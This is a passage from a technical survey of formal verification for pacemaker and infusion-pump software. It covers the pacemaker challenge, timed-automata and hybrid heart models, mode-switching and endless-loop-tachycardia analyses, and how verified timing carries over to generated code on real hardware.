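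The same model ignores ventricular beats for 500 ms after each beat or pulse, while the specification's nominal period is 320 ms. A natural beat 400 ms after the previous one should restart the timer, but in the model it does not. The refractory property only forbids responding too early, so a device that ignores beats for too long still satisfies it.

The heart in this model has six behaviours. It can beat normally, miss an atrial beat, miss a ventricular beat, miss both, or produce either beat late. It never beats early, so the search could not include a premature ventricular beat, which sets off endless loop tachycardia. Most of the other versions concentrate on the device and include little about the heart, although Jiang and colleagues were by then building more realistic heart models from timed automata.

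### The mock submission and the Dagstuhl seminar

SQRL's idea of simulated licensing grew into a mock regulatory submission by the Software Certification Consortium, a North American group that had issued the pacemaker problem as its first challenge. Larson calls the submission the most ambitious use of his specification, since it was meant to show that a product containing safety-critical software is safe. A verified model is only part of such an argument, as it is in the safety assurance cases that the FDA requests for pumps. The argument also needs evidence that the hardware runs the verified software correctly. For this purpose, McMaster was designing a second hardware platform to run verified software against an electrical simulator of the heart.

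In February 2014 Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, hosted a five-day seminar on the challenge. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers, regulators and medical practitioners (Dagstuhl, *The Pacemaker Challenge*, 2014). The list of 24 participants includes software and testing companies but no regulator or pacemaker manufacturer. Larson attended, but from Kansas State University. The organisers had prepared a catalogue of criteria for comparing solutions and planned a joint book. Afterwards Méry, Schätz and Wassyng (*The Pacemaker Challenge*, 2014) named the exchange of information and the book project as the main outcome. Neither source reports a verdict on a mock submission.

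### Results and influence

The challenge succeeded most clearly in teaching, which Wassyng and colleagues say they had not expected. Larson and a class at the University of Minnesota designed a hardware board, and Lawford made and sold 50 units of a modified version. Third-year engineering students at McMaster received formal requirements for the VVI mode and had one semester to design, implement and test it. Four groups chose the pacemaker in a student competition at a 2009 software engineering conference, and one won the prize for the best use of formal methods. Other researchers later generated code for the challenge hardware from verified models.

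The pacemaker challenge did less well as a research challenge. Wassyng and colleagues write that a grand challenge needs a clear point at which people know they have met it, and that this one was "not focussed enough". They add that the lack of focus had hurt them and that running a challenge takes resources. The comparison above supports this. Entrants could submit almost anything, so one group proved that its operations always have a result, another searched all 18 modes and a third drew diagrams, and nobody could say which had come closest to meeting the challenge. A short list of properties that every entry had to satisfy, with a few faulty pacemakers that a good method ought to reject, would have made the results comparable and might have caught the VVI error.

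The pacemaker work also benefited the tools. Luu and colleagues report that PAT gained the ability to check timed refinement, and Leemans and Amálio used the pacemaker to evaluate VCL. The developers of Overture, a free VDM tool, still offer Macedo's *PacemakerSeqPP* as an example model.

These publications mention no marketed pacemaker built from the challenge and no regulatory decision that relied on it, and the specification's disclaimer rules out the most direct route into products. Luu and colleagues describe work outside the challenge that came closer to a real device, in which a researcher named Wiggelinkhuizen modelled firmware designs from the manufacturer Vitatron. With a heart model attached, the search succeeded only for low to average heart rates, because at high rates the number of states grew too large. Checking one part of the design by itself soon uncovered a deadlock, a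 state in which the software gets stuck, but that fault was already known.

These models are also hard for clinicians to read. In *A PVS-Simulink Integrated Environment for Model-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bernardeschi, Domenici and Masci (2017) argue that the interfaces of model checkers such as UPPAAL suit formal-methods specialists but do little to help them discuss a model with medical experts. They connected a pacemaker model in the theorem prover PVS to a simulated heart so that a cardiologist could watch the two run together.

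In *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture*, Hare, Freitas and Pierce (2025) translated an existing VDM model of a brain implant's command interface into Kapture, a requirements tool from the company D-RisQ in which engineers fill in English sentence templates that have a formal meaning. The implant, developed in the CANDO research project, would prevent epileptic seizures by shining light on genetically modified neurons. Hare, who had no experience of formal methods, covered over 90% of the original model in eight weeks. He compared the two versions by working through sample runs by hand, and left automatic verification for later. D-RisQ commented that he had copied the VDM model into Kapture, when the tool is meant for higher-level requirements. The model describes how the chip exchanges commands and data with its light sources and sensors, and does not cover seizures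 or the brain.

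## 2010–2014: Heart models made of timed automata

Most entrants to the pacemaker challenge concentrated on the device, but a group at the University of Pennsylvania modelled the heart. Its first paper on the subject, *Real-time Heart Model for Implantable Cardiac Device Validation and Verification* (2010), described a heart model made of timed automata. Over the next few years the group built much simpler models for proofs and kept the realistic one for testing, while a group at Oxford added probabilities, voltages and a battery to this kind of model.

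### The random heart

The simplest of these heart models comes from the 2012 paper by Jiang and colleagues on a dual-chamber pacemaker. It consists of two unconnected automata, one for the atria and one for the ventricles. After each beat or pulse in its chamber, an automaton waits between a minimum and a maximum time and then produces a natural beat. The model does not fix the exact wait, so the checker has to consider every possible one. With a range of 500 to 800 ms, the ventricular automaton represents all ventricles that beat by themselves at 75 to 120 beats a minute, however irregularly. If both ranges run from zero to infinity, the model covers every input that a pacemaker could receive, including no beats at all.

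Five more automata make up the pacemaker, one for each basic timing interval. Jiang and colleagues set the lower rate interval to 1,000 ms, the AV delay to 150 ms, the upper rate interval to 400 ms, the PVARP to 100 ms and the ventricular refractory period to 150 ms. During a blanking period, the first 50 ms after a ventricular event, the device does not register atrial beats. From then until the PVARP ends, it registers them but does not respond. The model's PVARP is shorter than the 250 ms in the challenge specification, which makes endless loop tachycardia easier to start. The lower-rate automaton paces only the atria, and the AV automaton paces the ventricles.

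Jiang and colleagues checked two rules. The gap between ventricular events must never exceed 1,000 ms, and a ventricular pulse must never come less than 400 ms after a ventricular event. The first rule counts natural beats as well as pulses, so it avoids the mistake in Luu and colleagues' rate property. Both rules held. Because the heart model in the proof can behave in any way, they hold for this device model whatever rhythm the patient has.

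The 2012 paper covered one combination of settings. In a journal version published online in 2013, Jiang and colleagues checked all 8,000 combinations that they considered possible. The challenge specification allows far more, roughly 50 million for five of the settings. The journal version does not list the ranges and step sizes that produce the 8,000.

### Adding a mode switch

A pacemaker can pass both checks and still keep a resting patient at 150 beats a minute for hours. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for runs in which the device endangers a heart that would be safe without it. They gave the ventricles a moderate rate and used the checker to search for any run in which the ventricles nevertheless stay at the device's upper limit.

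One such run occurs when the atria beat abnormally fast. The atrioventricular node normally protects the ventricles because it recovers slowly and lets only some of the signals through. In the paper's example, the node lets through one of every three atrial beats, but the pacemaker bypasses the node and paces the ventricles after every second atrial beat, which raises their rate.

Manufacturers counter this with mode switching. The challenge specification's rule for it contradicts itself, so Jiang and colleagues used one from Boston Scientific's technical guide that can be programmed. The device adds one to a counter when the interval between atrial beats is shorter than 350 ms and subtracts one when it is longer. When the counter reaches 8, the device waits for eight more ventricular events. If the counter is still above zero, it switches from DDD to VDI, a mode in which atrial beats no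 longer trigger ventricular pulses. It returns to DDD when the counter reaches zero.

With this feature added, the upper limit still held but the lower limit failed. Suppose the last ventricular event was at 0 ms and the device is in VDI mode, in which the lower-rate automaton paces the ventricles at 1,000 ms. An atrial beat at 990 ms brings the counter to zero, so the device returns to DDD. The AV automaton now has to deliver the pulse, and it does so 150 ms after the atrial beat, at 1,140 ms. The pulse is latest, by almost 150 ms, when the atrial beat comes just before 1,000 ms. If the beat comes before 850 ms, the pulse isn't late, because the AV delay ends before 1,000 ms.

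A single gap of 1.15 seconds would hardly matter to a patient, but the fault is hard to find by testing. Each mode keeps to the lower limit by itself, so the fault appears only during the switch between them, and a tester would see it only if an atrial beat fell within a particular 150 ms window. Keeping the old deadline for one more beat would remove the fault.

The other failure is more serious, because the mode switch may never happen. Take atria that beat every 200 ms, or 300 times a minute, and a ventricular pulse at 0 ms:

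| Time | Event | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | Atrial beat | Misses it, because it falls in the blanking period |
| 210 ms | Atrial beat | Registers it and starts the AV delay |
| 360 ms | AV delay ends | Holds the pulse, because the upper limit requires 400 ms |
| 400 ms | Upper rate interval ends | Paces the ventricles |
| 410 ms | Atrial beat | Misses it |
| 610 ms | Atrial beat | Registers it, 400 ms after the last one it registered |

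As the pattern repeats, the device registers atrial beats 400 ms apart and counts every interval as slow, so the counter never rises. The ventricles stay at 150 beats a minute, the situation mode switching should end. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of run by restricting the atria to intervals of 100 to 200 ms and checking whether the device always switches modes eventually. In the 2013 version, they also found it in all their more detailed heart models and concluded that it could happen in a patient.

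Both failures occurred in a model of the pacemaker. Jiang and colleagues did not have the manufacturer's software, and they point out that a real device might not behave this way. They suggest replaying such runs on a real pacemaker. The group had built a hardware version of its heart model for such tests.

### Endless loop tachycardia

In endless loop tachycardia, the signal from each ventricular pulse travels back up to the atria and triggers the next pulse. Suppose this takes 200 ms. The device paces the ventricles at 0 ms, and the signal reaches the atria at 200 ms, after the PVARP has ended. The device registers this as an atrial beat and starts the AV delay, which ends at 350 ms, but the upper rate limit delays the next pulse until 400 ms. The signal from that pulse reaches the atria at 600 ms, and the cycle repeats. The heart beats 150 times a minute until something interrupts the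 loop.

Boston Scientific's algorithm checks for a ventricular rate at the upper limit, a regular alternation of ventricular pulses and atrial beats, and a steady delay between the two. After a set number of such cycles, the device lengthens the PVARP to 500 ms for one cycle. The signal that arrives at 200 ms then falls inside the refractory period and triggers nothing. If the heart does not beat on its own, the device paces the atria at 850 ms and the ventricles at 1,000 ms. By then a signal from the atria is usually travelling down to the ventricles, so the signal from the ventricular pulse collides with it, or meets tissue that is still recovering, and does not reach the atria.

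The device cannot keep the long setting permanently. With an AV delay of 150 ms and a PVARP of 500 ms, it would ignore the atria for 650 ms after each atrial beat it follows, so it could not follow a heart rate above 92 beats a minute during exercise.

With the algorithm in place, the checker no longer found the loop, and both rate limits still held. But UPPAAL cannot store an earlier clock value, so the model cannot compare each delay with the previous one, as the real algorithm does. Jiang and colleagues replaced the comparison with a fixed range of 150 to 200 ms, which fits the delays in their heart model. In a patient whose backward conduction takes 300 ms, the loop would repeat every 450 ms, or 133 times a minute. The algorithm would not respond because this rate is below the upper limit. The checker would not report the loop either, because the specification covers only runs at the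 upper limit.

The checker did not find the loop until Jiang and colleagues added backward conduction to the heart model. They added it because they already knew of the hazard from the medical literature. They would have had no such reason to change the model for a hazard nobody knew about.

The heart model missed the loop because it restricted both chambers to natural beats more than 400 ms apart. The random heart with the range from zero to infinity contains the loop, as the 2013 version shows, because its atria can beat at any moment, including 200 ms after every pulse. But the same run could also represent a patient whose atria are beating fast while the pacemaker follows them correctly. Jiang and Mangharam describe this as a general limit of such devices, which sense so little that they can't always distinguish different conditions.

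### A family of hearts

The loose model therefore shows too much and the restricted one too little. Jiang and colleagues' answer in the 2013 version was to build several hearts, each of which allows everything that the more detailed ones allow:

| Heart | Parts | What it no longer represents |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | A great many patches, each resting, passing on a signal or recovering | |
| Network | Atria, atrioventricular node, ventricles and the two paths between them | Most individual patches |
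| Two points and a path | Atria, ventricles and a path that may or may not pass a signal on, in either direction | The recovery time of the node |
| Random | Atria and ventricles | Any connection between them |

The tissue model is too large to check and serves as the starting point for the others. The formal relation between the hearts is timed simulation. A looser heart simulates a more detailed one if it can match every event and every wait of the detailed heart, step by step and with the same timing. The relation survives when a pacemaker P runs alongside. For hearts H and H′:

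if H′ simulates H, then H′ ‖ P simulates H ‖ P.

A rule that holds on every run of the random heart model therefore also holds on every run of the other models. No tool can automatically check that one heart model simulates another, so the group proved this by hand. They published one of the proofs, for the step from the network model to the model with two points and a path.

The steps also depend on medical assumptions. Reducing the tissue to a few points requires that the omitted patches never start beats themselves and recover quickly enough never to block a signal. The paper states the reduction only for paths that do not form a circuit, but many dangerous tachycardias come from a signal that keeps travelling around a circuit of tissue. For these patients the two rate limits still hold, because the random heart allows any input, but results that rely on the two middle models do not automatically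 apply.

Verification starts with the random heart. If a rule fails there, someone checks whether a more detailed heart could produce the same run. When Jiang and colleagues modelled racing atria with two points and a path, the checker returned a run in which every atrial beat reached the ventricles naturally, so the ventricles raced without any pacing. That run is impossible in the network, where the atrioventricular node is still recovering when the second signal arrives and so blocks it. The researchers discarded the run and repeated the search with the network. The checker then returned a run in which the pacemaker itself drove the ventricles, which was the hazard they were looking for.

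The endless loop needed a different treatment because its run was possible but ambiguous. In the model with a path, a backward signal and a natural atrial beat are separate events, so the group could forbid fast natural beats while still allowing the backward signal. The checker then returned only the loop. The same restriction no longer harmed the search because the heart had another way to make the atria beat.

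Jiang and colleagues did all of this by hand, including judging which runs a real heart could produce. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (Jiang, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) automated part of the work. The software applies abstraction rules to a starting set of heart models with different conditions and arranges the results in a tree, whose root covers all possible inputs to the pacemaker. When the pacemaker violates a requirement, the software searches the tree and returns the most detailed counterexamples it can find, each with the heart condition in which it occurs. An expert still decides whether the counterexamples are medically valid, and the software cannot link a counterexample to a condition missing from the starting set.

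### The virtual heart

A heart model that allows many behaviors is useful for a proof, but a test needs a model that does one thing at a time. *Cyber-Physical Modeling of Implantable Cardiac Medical Devices* (Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam, 2011) describes the group's Virtual Heart Model, a network of points and paths like the one above, with formulas in place of the ranges.

The formulas capture how tissue reacts to an early signal. After a beat, a point first cannot respond at all, for a time T. It then enters a partial recovery phase of length R, in which it can respond but not normally. If a signal arrives t ms into this phase, let x = 1 − t/R, which is 1 at the start of the phase and 0 at the end. The next T is:

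ordinary tissue: T = T_min + (1 − x³)(T_max − T_min)

atrioventricular node: T = T_min + (1 − (1 − x)³)(T_max − T_min)

A very early signal shortens the next blocking period, T, to its minimum in ordinary heart tissue but lengthens it to its maximum in the atrioventricular (AV) node. The node therefore blocks for longer when signals arrive faster, which protects the ventricles when the atria beat too fast. A model without this difference would give wrong results for any pacemaker feature that deals with fast atrial rhythms.

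The virtual heart also places its points on a flat map of the heart and computes the electrical signal that a lead at a given position would pick up, so it can represent faults such as a lead that has moved, which the simpler models cannot. Its inventors used it to simulate a normal rhythm, a slow sinus rhythm, a partial block in the node, a tachycardia caused by a circuit, and the two pacemaker-induced conditions. They acknowledge that this list is not exhaustive and that the nonlinear formulas make standard model checkers for timed automata hard to use, so a successful test covers only the simulated runs.

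Far more detailed heart models already existed, some with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Jiang and colleagues rejected them because nobody could fit so many parameters to one patient, and because a pacemaker senses the heart through only two or three electrodes.

### Probabilities, voltages and a battery

Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford reused the Penn pacemaker model but replaced its heart model. In *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* (2012), Chen, Diciolla and colleagues objected that the random heart produces extremely irregular rhythms that no person has. They used equations that generate a realistic electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity from the skin, and derived the times of atrial and ventricular beats from it. In its slow mode, this heart beat 43 times in a minute without a pacemaker and 69 times with one. When the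 heart was in its normal or fast mode, the pacemaker correctly delivered no pulses.

They then let the heart change mode at random every 30 seconds. The first period was normal with probability 0.4, and slow or fast with probability 0.3 each. Each later period was normal with probability 0.9, and slow or fast with probability 0.05 each. They computed the probability that the heart rate stays between 60 and 100 throughout. The pacemaker raised this probability from 0.324 to 0.632 for three periods and from 0.172 to 0.464 for nine. The computation for nine periods took almost 17 hours.

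These figures reveal less about the pacemaker than they seem to. For n periods, the results match two short formulas:

without the pacemaker: 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

with the pacemaker: 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The first is the probability that every period is normal, and the second is the probability that no period is fast. So the pacemaker model corrected every slow period and no fast one. Both numbers otherwise depend on the switching probabilities. The researchers chose these themselves, so 0.464 does not describe an actual patient, though they say one could learn the probabilities from a patient's data.

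*Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models* (Chen, Diciolla and colleagues, 2014) presents the group's later heart model, a network of 33 cells with delays between them. One cell is the sinoatrial node, 14 belong to the atria and 18 to the ventricles. Each cell has a voltage that rises and falls according to equations. The model is called hybrid because it combines continuous quantities such as voltage with discrete changes of state. Unlike the electrocardiogram model, it represents how signals travel, so it can show a pacemaker speeding up the ventricles when the atria beat too fast.

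The model can also represent a pulse that fails to make the heart beat, for example because a worn or badly placed lead delivers too little current. A cell in the model responds only if the voltage crosses its threshold, and Chen and colleagues added random noise to each pulse. As the noise weakened the pulses, the ventricles beat less often. The group also added a battery model and measured how the charge left after a minute depends on the AV delay and the upper limit. They had no figures from a manufacturer, so they assumed how much each part of the device consumes.

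No model checker can search all runs of such a system, so the group sampled runs. For the racing atria, they simulated 11,505 one-minute runs with mode switching, and the heart rate was normal in 9,017 (78%). They do not analyse the other 2,488, so it is unclear whether the device, the heart model or the strict definition of a normal minute accounts for them.

They report 99% confidence that the true probability lies within 0.01 of this figure. They took the number of runs from a standard formula:

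N = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error and 1 − δ the confidence, and both ε and δ were 0.01. The formula requires the natural logarithm, which gives 26,492 runs, but the figure of 11,505 comes from a base-ten logarithm. With 11,505 runs, the formula guarantees only about 80% confidence. The mistake has little effect in this case because the formula is conservative, and the usual approximation for a proportion near 78% gives about 99% confidence.

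The two groups disagreed about whether it was worth modelling the heart's voltage. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a failed check on the random heart model is inconclusive, because the model may have done something no real heart can do. Jiang and colleagues answered in 2013 that a pacemaker senses only the times at which the tissue near its leads activates, so modelling voltage adds a lot of complexity for little benefit. They added that it reduces accuracy, because the checker can no longer examine every run. Voltage is irrelevant to whether a device respects its time limits, and the family of heart models deals with impossible runs without it. But a timed automaton that treats every pulse as a beat cannot be used to calculate how often a weak pulse fails or how long the battery lasts.

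### Comparison with real hearts

The random heart needs no data from patients to support the two rate limits, because it excludes nothing. Every other result depends on a heart that resembles real ones, and the evidence for that is thin:

| Heart | Source of its behaviour | Check against real hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Two points and a path, network | General cardiology, with ranges for each delay | None reported; the proofs relate the models to one another |
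| Virtual Heart Model | Recovery and delay curves approximated from published clinical data | Reproduces a variety of common arrhythmias |
| Electrocardiogram equations | A published generator whose curves fit real recordings | None reported for the switching probabilities |
| 33 cells | A published model of a single cell, with delays between cells | No data from individual patients |

The virtual heart has the best support, but its developers report results for each arrhythmia, not for each patient. A model that produces a partial block when its parameters are suitably chosen includes the mechanisms needed for one. Showing that it predicts how a particular person's heart responds to a pulse is harder and requires the kind of comparison that the FDA guidance recommends.

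The Oxford papers use "validate" more loosely. In *A Simulink Hybrid Heart Model for Quantitative Verification of Cardiac Pacemakers*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues say they validated their heart model by running it with a pacemaker model. This shows that the two models work together, but a heart model unlike any patient's heart could pass the same test.

### Later models, up to 2026

Work after 2014 moved towards individual patients. *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, by Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska, extended the Oxford approach to pacemakers that raise their rate when the wearer is active. A fixed pair of limits is not enough for these devices, because the right rate depends on the patient's activity and on settings that differ from person to person.

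*Cardiac Electrical Modeling for Closed-loop Validation of Implantable Devices*, from the University of Auckland, uses an abstract heart model to study harm that the device itself causes, and reports that clinicians have observed such outcomes in patients. This is evidence that the failures found with the model are not artefacts, although it concerns types of failure and not the model's accuracy for any one heart. *Closing the Loop* automates the testing with software that generates a test, runs the device against the heart model, scores the result and uses an optimiser to choose the next test. This method finds failures faster than random testing but cannot prove that none are left. Other researchers have used simulated hearts in virtual trials of implanted defibrillators.

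The most detailed of these heart models to run alongside a real pacemaker dates from 2026. *Real-Time Heart Disease Models with Closed-Loop Device Interaction*, by Allen, Adhikari and colleagues, builds the conduction network from CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. Its example network has 943 points and 2,820 connections, compared with three points and two paths in the Penn network. The model simulates 30 seconds of heartbeat in about 21 seconds, which is fast enough to connect it to a physical pacemaker, with a delay of about 5 ms between the two. Allen, Adhikari and colleagues have also altered the network to represent heart failure and simulated long arrhythmias that produce complicated signals for a DDD pacemaker.

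The scans supply the shape of a patient's heart, which the earlier models lacked. They do not measure how fast a signal travels through the tissue or how long the tissue takes to recover, and the pacemaker's behaviour depends on both. The 2,820 connections also require far more values than any physician could measure in one patient. The Penn group had raised this objection to detailed heart models in 2011.

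## 2010–2015: Carrying verified timing into running code

The proofs described so far are about models, but a patient's device runs a program on a chip. In a timed automaton, transitions take no time and clocks are exact. A processor, however, reads its inputs at intervals, needs time to compute, may have to finish another task first, and keeps time with a clock that runs slightly fast or slow. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied how far timing properties proved for a model still hold for code running on a chip.

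### A pulse that comes late

Boston Scientific's challenge specification includes an emergency setting that paces the ventricles at 65 beats a minute, with a tolerance of 8 ms. The pulse is therefore due 923 ms after the last ventricular event and must come by 931 ms. A checker can prove that the gap never exceeds 923 ms in a model like the small pacing timer.

Suppose the real processor reads the lead once a millisecond. If the heart beats just after a reading, the program restarts its clock almost 1 ms late. When that clock reaches 923, the program needs perhaps 0.4 ms to deliver the pulse, which comes about 924.4 ms after the beat. The device therefore violates the proved rule, although the pulse is well within the tolerance. If the processor is also busy with another task for 10 ms, the pulse comes at about 934 ms, which is outside the tolerance. A clock that runs 1% slow would add about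 9 ms by itself.

If every event in the device comes between 0 and Δ later than in the model, then the gap G between two events satisfies:

G_model − Δ ≤ G_device ≤ G_model + Δ

The gap between two events is longest when the first is on time and the second is late, and shortest when the first is late and the second is on time. Lateness can therefore violate a minimum gap, such as the one set by the upper rate limit, as well as a maximum. For a maximum gap L, a developer can either prove the weaker rule that the gap never exceeds L + Δ, or keep the limit L and make the model meet the stricter limit L − Δ.

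This calculation assumes that a delay only shifts events, but a delay can also change what the device does. If the ventricular refractory period is 320 ms and the heart beats naturally at 319.5 ms, the model ignores the beat and paces at 923 ms. A device that processes the beat half a millisecond late, at 320 ms, may count it, restart the clock and pace at about 1,243 ms, which is 320 ms later than in the model. This patient is in no danger, since the heart did beat, but adding Δ to the final number would not have predicted the change. It is safer to put the delay into the model and run the checker again.

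### A single-chamber pacemaker

Jee, Lee and Sokolsky (2010), in *Assurance Cases in Model-Driven Development of the Pacemaker Software*, did this for a VVI pacemaker with hysteresis, the longer wait after a natural beat. Using a heart model that can beat at any moment, they proved in UPPAAL that the software never gets stuck, never exceeds the normal wait or the hysteresis wait, and accepts no beat during the refractory period.

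Jee and colleagues produced the C code with a method adapted from TIMES, a tool that generates code from timed automata. The code targeted the pacemaker challenge's hardware, an 8-bit microcontroller running at 40 MHz. The program is a single loop that looks for a transition whose condition holds, takes it and starts again. The researchers ran it in a software simulator of the chip and checked the properties at the end of every pass through the loop.

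The refractory property held from the start, but the two limits on waiting needed a correction, because a loop that checks the time late can only lengthen a wait. Jee and colleagues measured how late the program was, relaxed the conditions in the code by that amount so that pulses would come no later than intended, and made the same change in the model. They then repeated the model checking, regenerated the code, and found no more violations in their tests.

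The tests covered every kind of two-event sequence, classified by its timing relative to the refractory period and the pacing interval. Sequences of two are reasonable for this device because the next wait depends only on whether the last event was a beat or a pulse. But tests may miss the longest possible delay, so the researchers suggest aiT, which computes a program's worst-case running time, where more assurance is needed. Their check also covers only time on the program's own clock, not the delay between the program's command and the pulse at the electrode.

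They arranged the evidence as an assurance case, the kind of structured argument that the FDA asks pump manufacturers for. They argued that the model has the desired properties, that the code generator translates the model correctly, and that the code has those properties within the tolerance. They assumed that the hardware is reliable and that the designer found all the important safety properties in the specification.

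### From UPPAAL to Stateflow

The code from TIMES needed manual changes, and each of them could introduce an error. Pajic, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Safety-Critical Medical Device Development Using the UPP2SF Model*, describe a tool, first published in 2012, that avoids most of this work. It translates a UPPAAL model into Stateflow, a commercial language for state machines that engineers can simulate and turn into C automatically. The main rules are:

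| UPPAAL | Stateflow |
|---|---|
| Automaton | A state that is active alongside the others |
| Location within an automaton | A substate, with one active at a time |
| Value of clock x | n_x, the value on entering the substate, plus the 1 ms ticks since then |
| Condition x ≥ n | after(n − n_x, clk), which is true from that tick on |
| Broadcast message | An event sent by an added control state, which runs last |
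| Committed location, which the model must leave before anything else happens | A counter that blocks other transitions while it is above zero |

UPPAAL's clocks take any real value, whereas the translated chart counts whole ticks. Pajic and colleagues prove that whole ticks are enough if no condition has the form x > n. They consider runs in which every transition happens as soon as it can. A transition that is possible at 7.4 ms must have a condition like x ≥ 7, so it was already possible at 7 ms. Every transition in such a run therefore happens on a whole millisecond. A condition such as x > 7 would break the argument because there is no first moment at which it is true.

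The translated chart follows one run of the UPPAAL model, which is enough to preserve a verified safety property because such a property holds on every run. This argument depends on the researchers' own description of how the relevant part of Stateflow behaves, since Stateflow has no complete formal definition. The argument also covers only the whole chart, which includes a model of the heart. The researchers had to remove the heart model before generating the pacemaker's code, so they relied on tests to check the separated pacemaker.

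In each tick, an earlier, hand-drawn Stateflow pacemaker from the same university checked whether to pace the ventricles before it checked whether the upper rate interval had ended. A pulse waiting for the interval to end was therefore delayed until the next tick, a millisecond later. The delay is harmless to a patient, but it violated the requirement as written. The translated chart avoids it by repeating its checks within the same tick whenever a transition has occurred.

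Pajic and colleagues ran the generated code every millisecond on a Texas Instruments microcontroller board with nanoRK, a small real-time operating system. A signal generator stood in for the heart. They measured these running times:

| Processor speed | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MHz | 0.092 ms | 0.370 ms |
| 4 MHz | 0.181 ms | 0.738 ms |

All of these times are below 1 ms, but some runs might take longer than any that were measured. The team therefore added a counter to the UPPAAL model and proved that the chart never makes more than five passes in one tick. If the shortest measured run was a single pass, and every pass takes about as long, then five passes take about 0.42 ms at 8 MHz and 0.84 ms at 4 MHz.

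Inputs add another delay. When the lead senses a beat, the hardware interrupts the processor, which only sets a flag. The program reads the flag at the next tick, up to 1 ms later. Running the program immediately would cause a different error. If a beat restarts a clock halfway between two ticks, the next tick sets that clock to 1 ms after only half a millisecond. Pajic and colleagues accepted the delay. Their UPPAAL model already had a buffer between heart and pacemaker, with a minimum and a maximum delay, so they raised the maximum by 1 ms and verified the safety properties again.

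### The pump and its platform

In 2011, Kim and colleagues used TIMES to generate C code for the generic PCA pump. The generated code also contained their model of the user and the hardware, which was so entangled with the pump's own code that it was hard to remove. They therefore replaced each message from outside the pump with a shared variable before generating the code, and wrote a separate routine by hand that sets the variable when somebody presses a button.

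In the model, a button press and the pump's response are a single instantaneous step, but in the program they are several. The published pseudocode checks that the pump is infusing, then records the request for an extra dose. If an alarm stops the infusion between these two steps, the request is still recorded, and the pump could deliver the dose when the infusion resumes. Holding a lock across both steps would prevent this. The model checker could not have found the problem because the handwritten routine was not in the model. Kim and colleagues call this part of the work the most error-prone.

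For testing, they reused the motor, buzzer and sensors of a second-hand infusion pump and ran their software under Linux on a separate processor. Another computer sent button presses and hardware faults over a network and compared the pump's states with the model's. To put the pump in a particular state, such as paused, they had UPPAAL try to prove the state unreachable, and the counterexample gave the sequence of inputs needed to reach it. In the test they describe in full, they left the pump paused for longer than the limit, and it raised the alarm.

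In *Platform-Specific Timing Verification Framework in Model-Based Implementation* (2015), Kim, Feng and colleagues included the platform in their model. Their example requires an extra dose to start within 500 ms of the patient's request, an illustrative limit. A model that lets the software use all 500 ms meets this requirement. In one of their platform descriptions, the input hardware takes up to 3 ms, the processor runs the code every 100 ms, and the output hardware takes up to 3 ms. A request that just misses one run of the code waits for the next, so the dose may start 606 ms or more after the request. The extra delay hardly matters for pain relief, but the same delay would apply to stopping the pump for an air bubble.

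Their algorithm takes the original model and a description of the platform, including how it reads inputs, how often it runs the code and how it passes on results. It returns a platform-specific model, for which the checker can verify a relaxed bound Δ′:

if the platform-specific model meets Δ′, then the device meets Δ′.

The researchers aim to establish this implication, but whether it holds depends on how closely the new model matches the hardware. They describe the two as similar in timing and say that calling them the same would require more assumptions. In their infusion pump case study, the measured delay stayed within the verified bound.

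If Δ′ is longer than the requirement allows, the developer can change the platform or make the software faster. In a doctoral thesis on PCA pumps, Kim (2015) proposes adjusting the timing values in the code to compensate for the platform. For example, if the platform adds 106 ms, the software would have to respond within 394 ms to meet the 500 ms requirement.

### The heart on a chip

A signal generator tests a pacemaker only in open loop, because its signals do not respond to the pacemaker's pulses. In 2013 Jiang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a closed-loop test platform called Heart-on-a-Chip, which Srivathsan presents in a lecture in *Automata for Real-time Systems*. They automatically generated a hardware version of Penn's Virtual Heart Model and put it on a programmable chip. An analog circuit isolates and weakens the signals so that the chip can connect to a commercial pacemaker,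 in this case one from Boston Scientific. The pacemaker senses the simulated heart, and its pulses change the heart's next beats.

The case study is endless loop tachycardia, a known hazard, so it demonstrates the test method and does not report a new fault. The method is still useful to a regulator or hospital because it works on a finished device and does not require the manufacturer's code.

A test rig also adds its own delays, which matter when the tolerance is 8 ms. Allen and colleagues' real-time heart model has a 5 ms delay, so a pulse that appears 10 ms late may still be within the tolerance. Testers therefore have to measure the rig's delay and correct for it.

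### What the proofs take on trust

| | Jee and colleagues | Pajic and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Single-chamber pacemaker | Dual-chamber pacemaker | PCA pump |
| Code generator | Adapted from TIMES, with manual changes | Simulink's commercial generator | TIMES, with a handwritten interface |
| What runs the code | A single loop on the chip | nanoRK | Linux |
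| Evidence about timing | Tests in a simulator | Measured times and a proved limit on passes | Tests on pump hardware |

All three projects trusted their compilers and code generators, but they disagreed about how far to trust one generator, TIMES. Jee and colleagues cite a published correctness argument for TIMES as evidence in their assurance case, and Kim and colleagues say that it guarantees code consistent with the model. Pajic and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison of code generators, say that its code may not respect committed locations. The Heart-on-a-Chip paper overstates the reliability of the Stateflow toolchain when it says that the toolchain guarantees that verified properties survive translation and code generation. Pajic and colleagues say that their translation cannot be formally proved correct without a formal definition of Stateflow. The commercial code generator adds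 another unproved step.

Later work outside medicine has extended timing proofs to compiled code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the C source. *VeriRT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the pump researchers, uses that proof to show that real-time systems distributed over several computers meet abstract timing specifications down to the assembly code. The proof assistant Coq checked every step of the argument. Pacemaker or pump software built this way would no longer depend on an unproved compiler or on someone's interpretation of Stateflow's manual.

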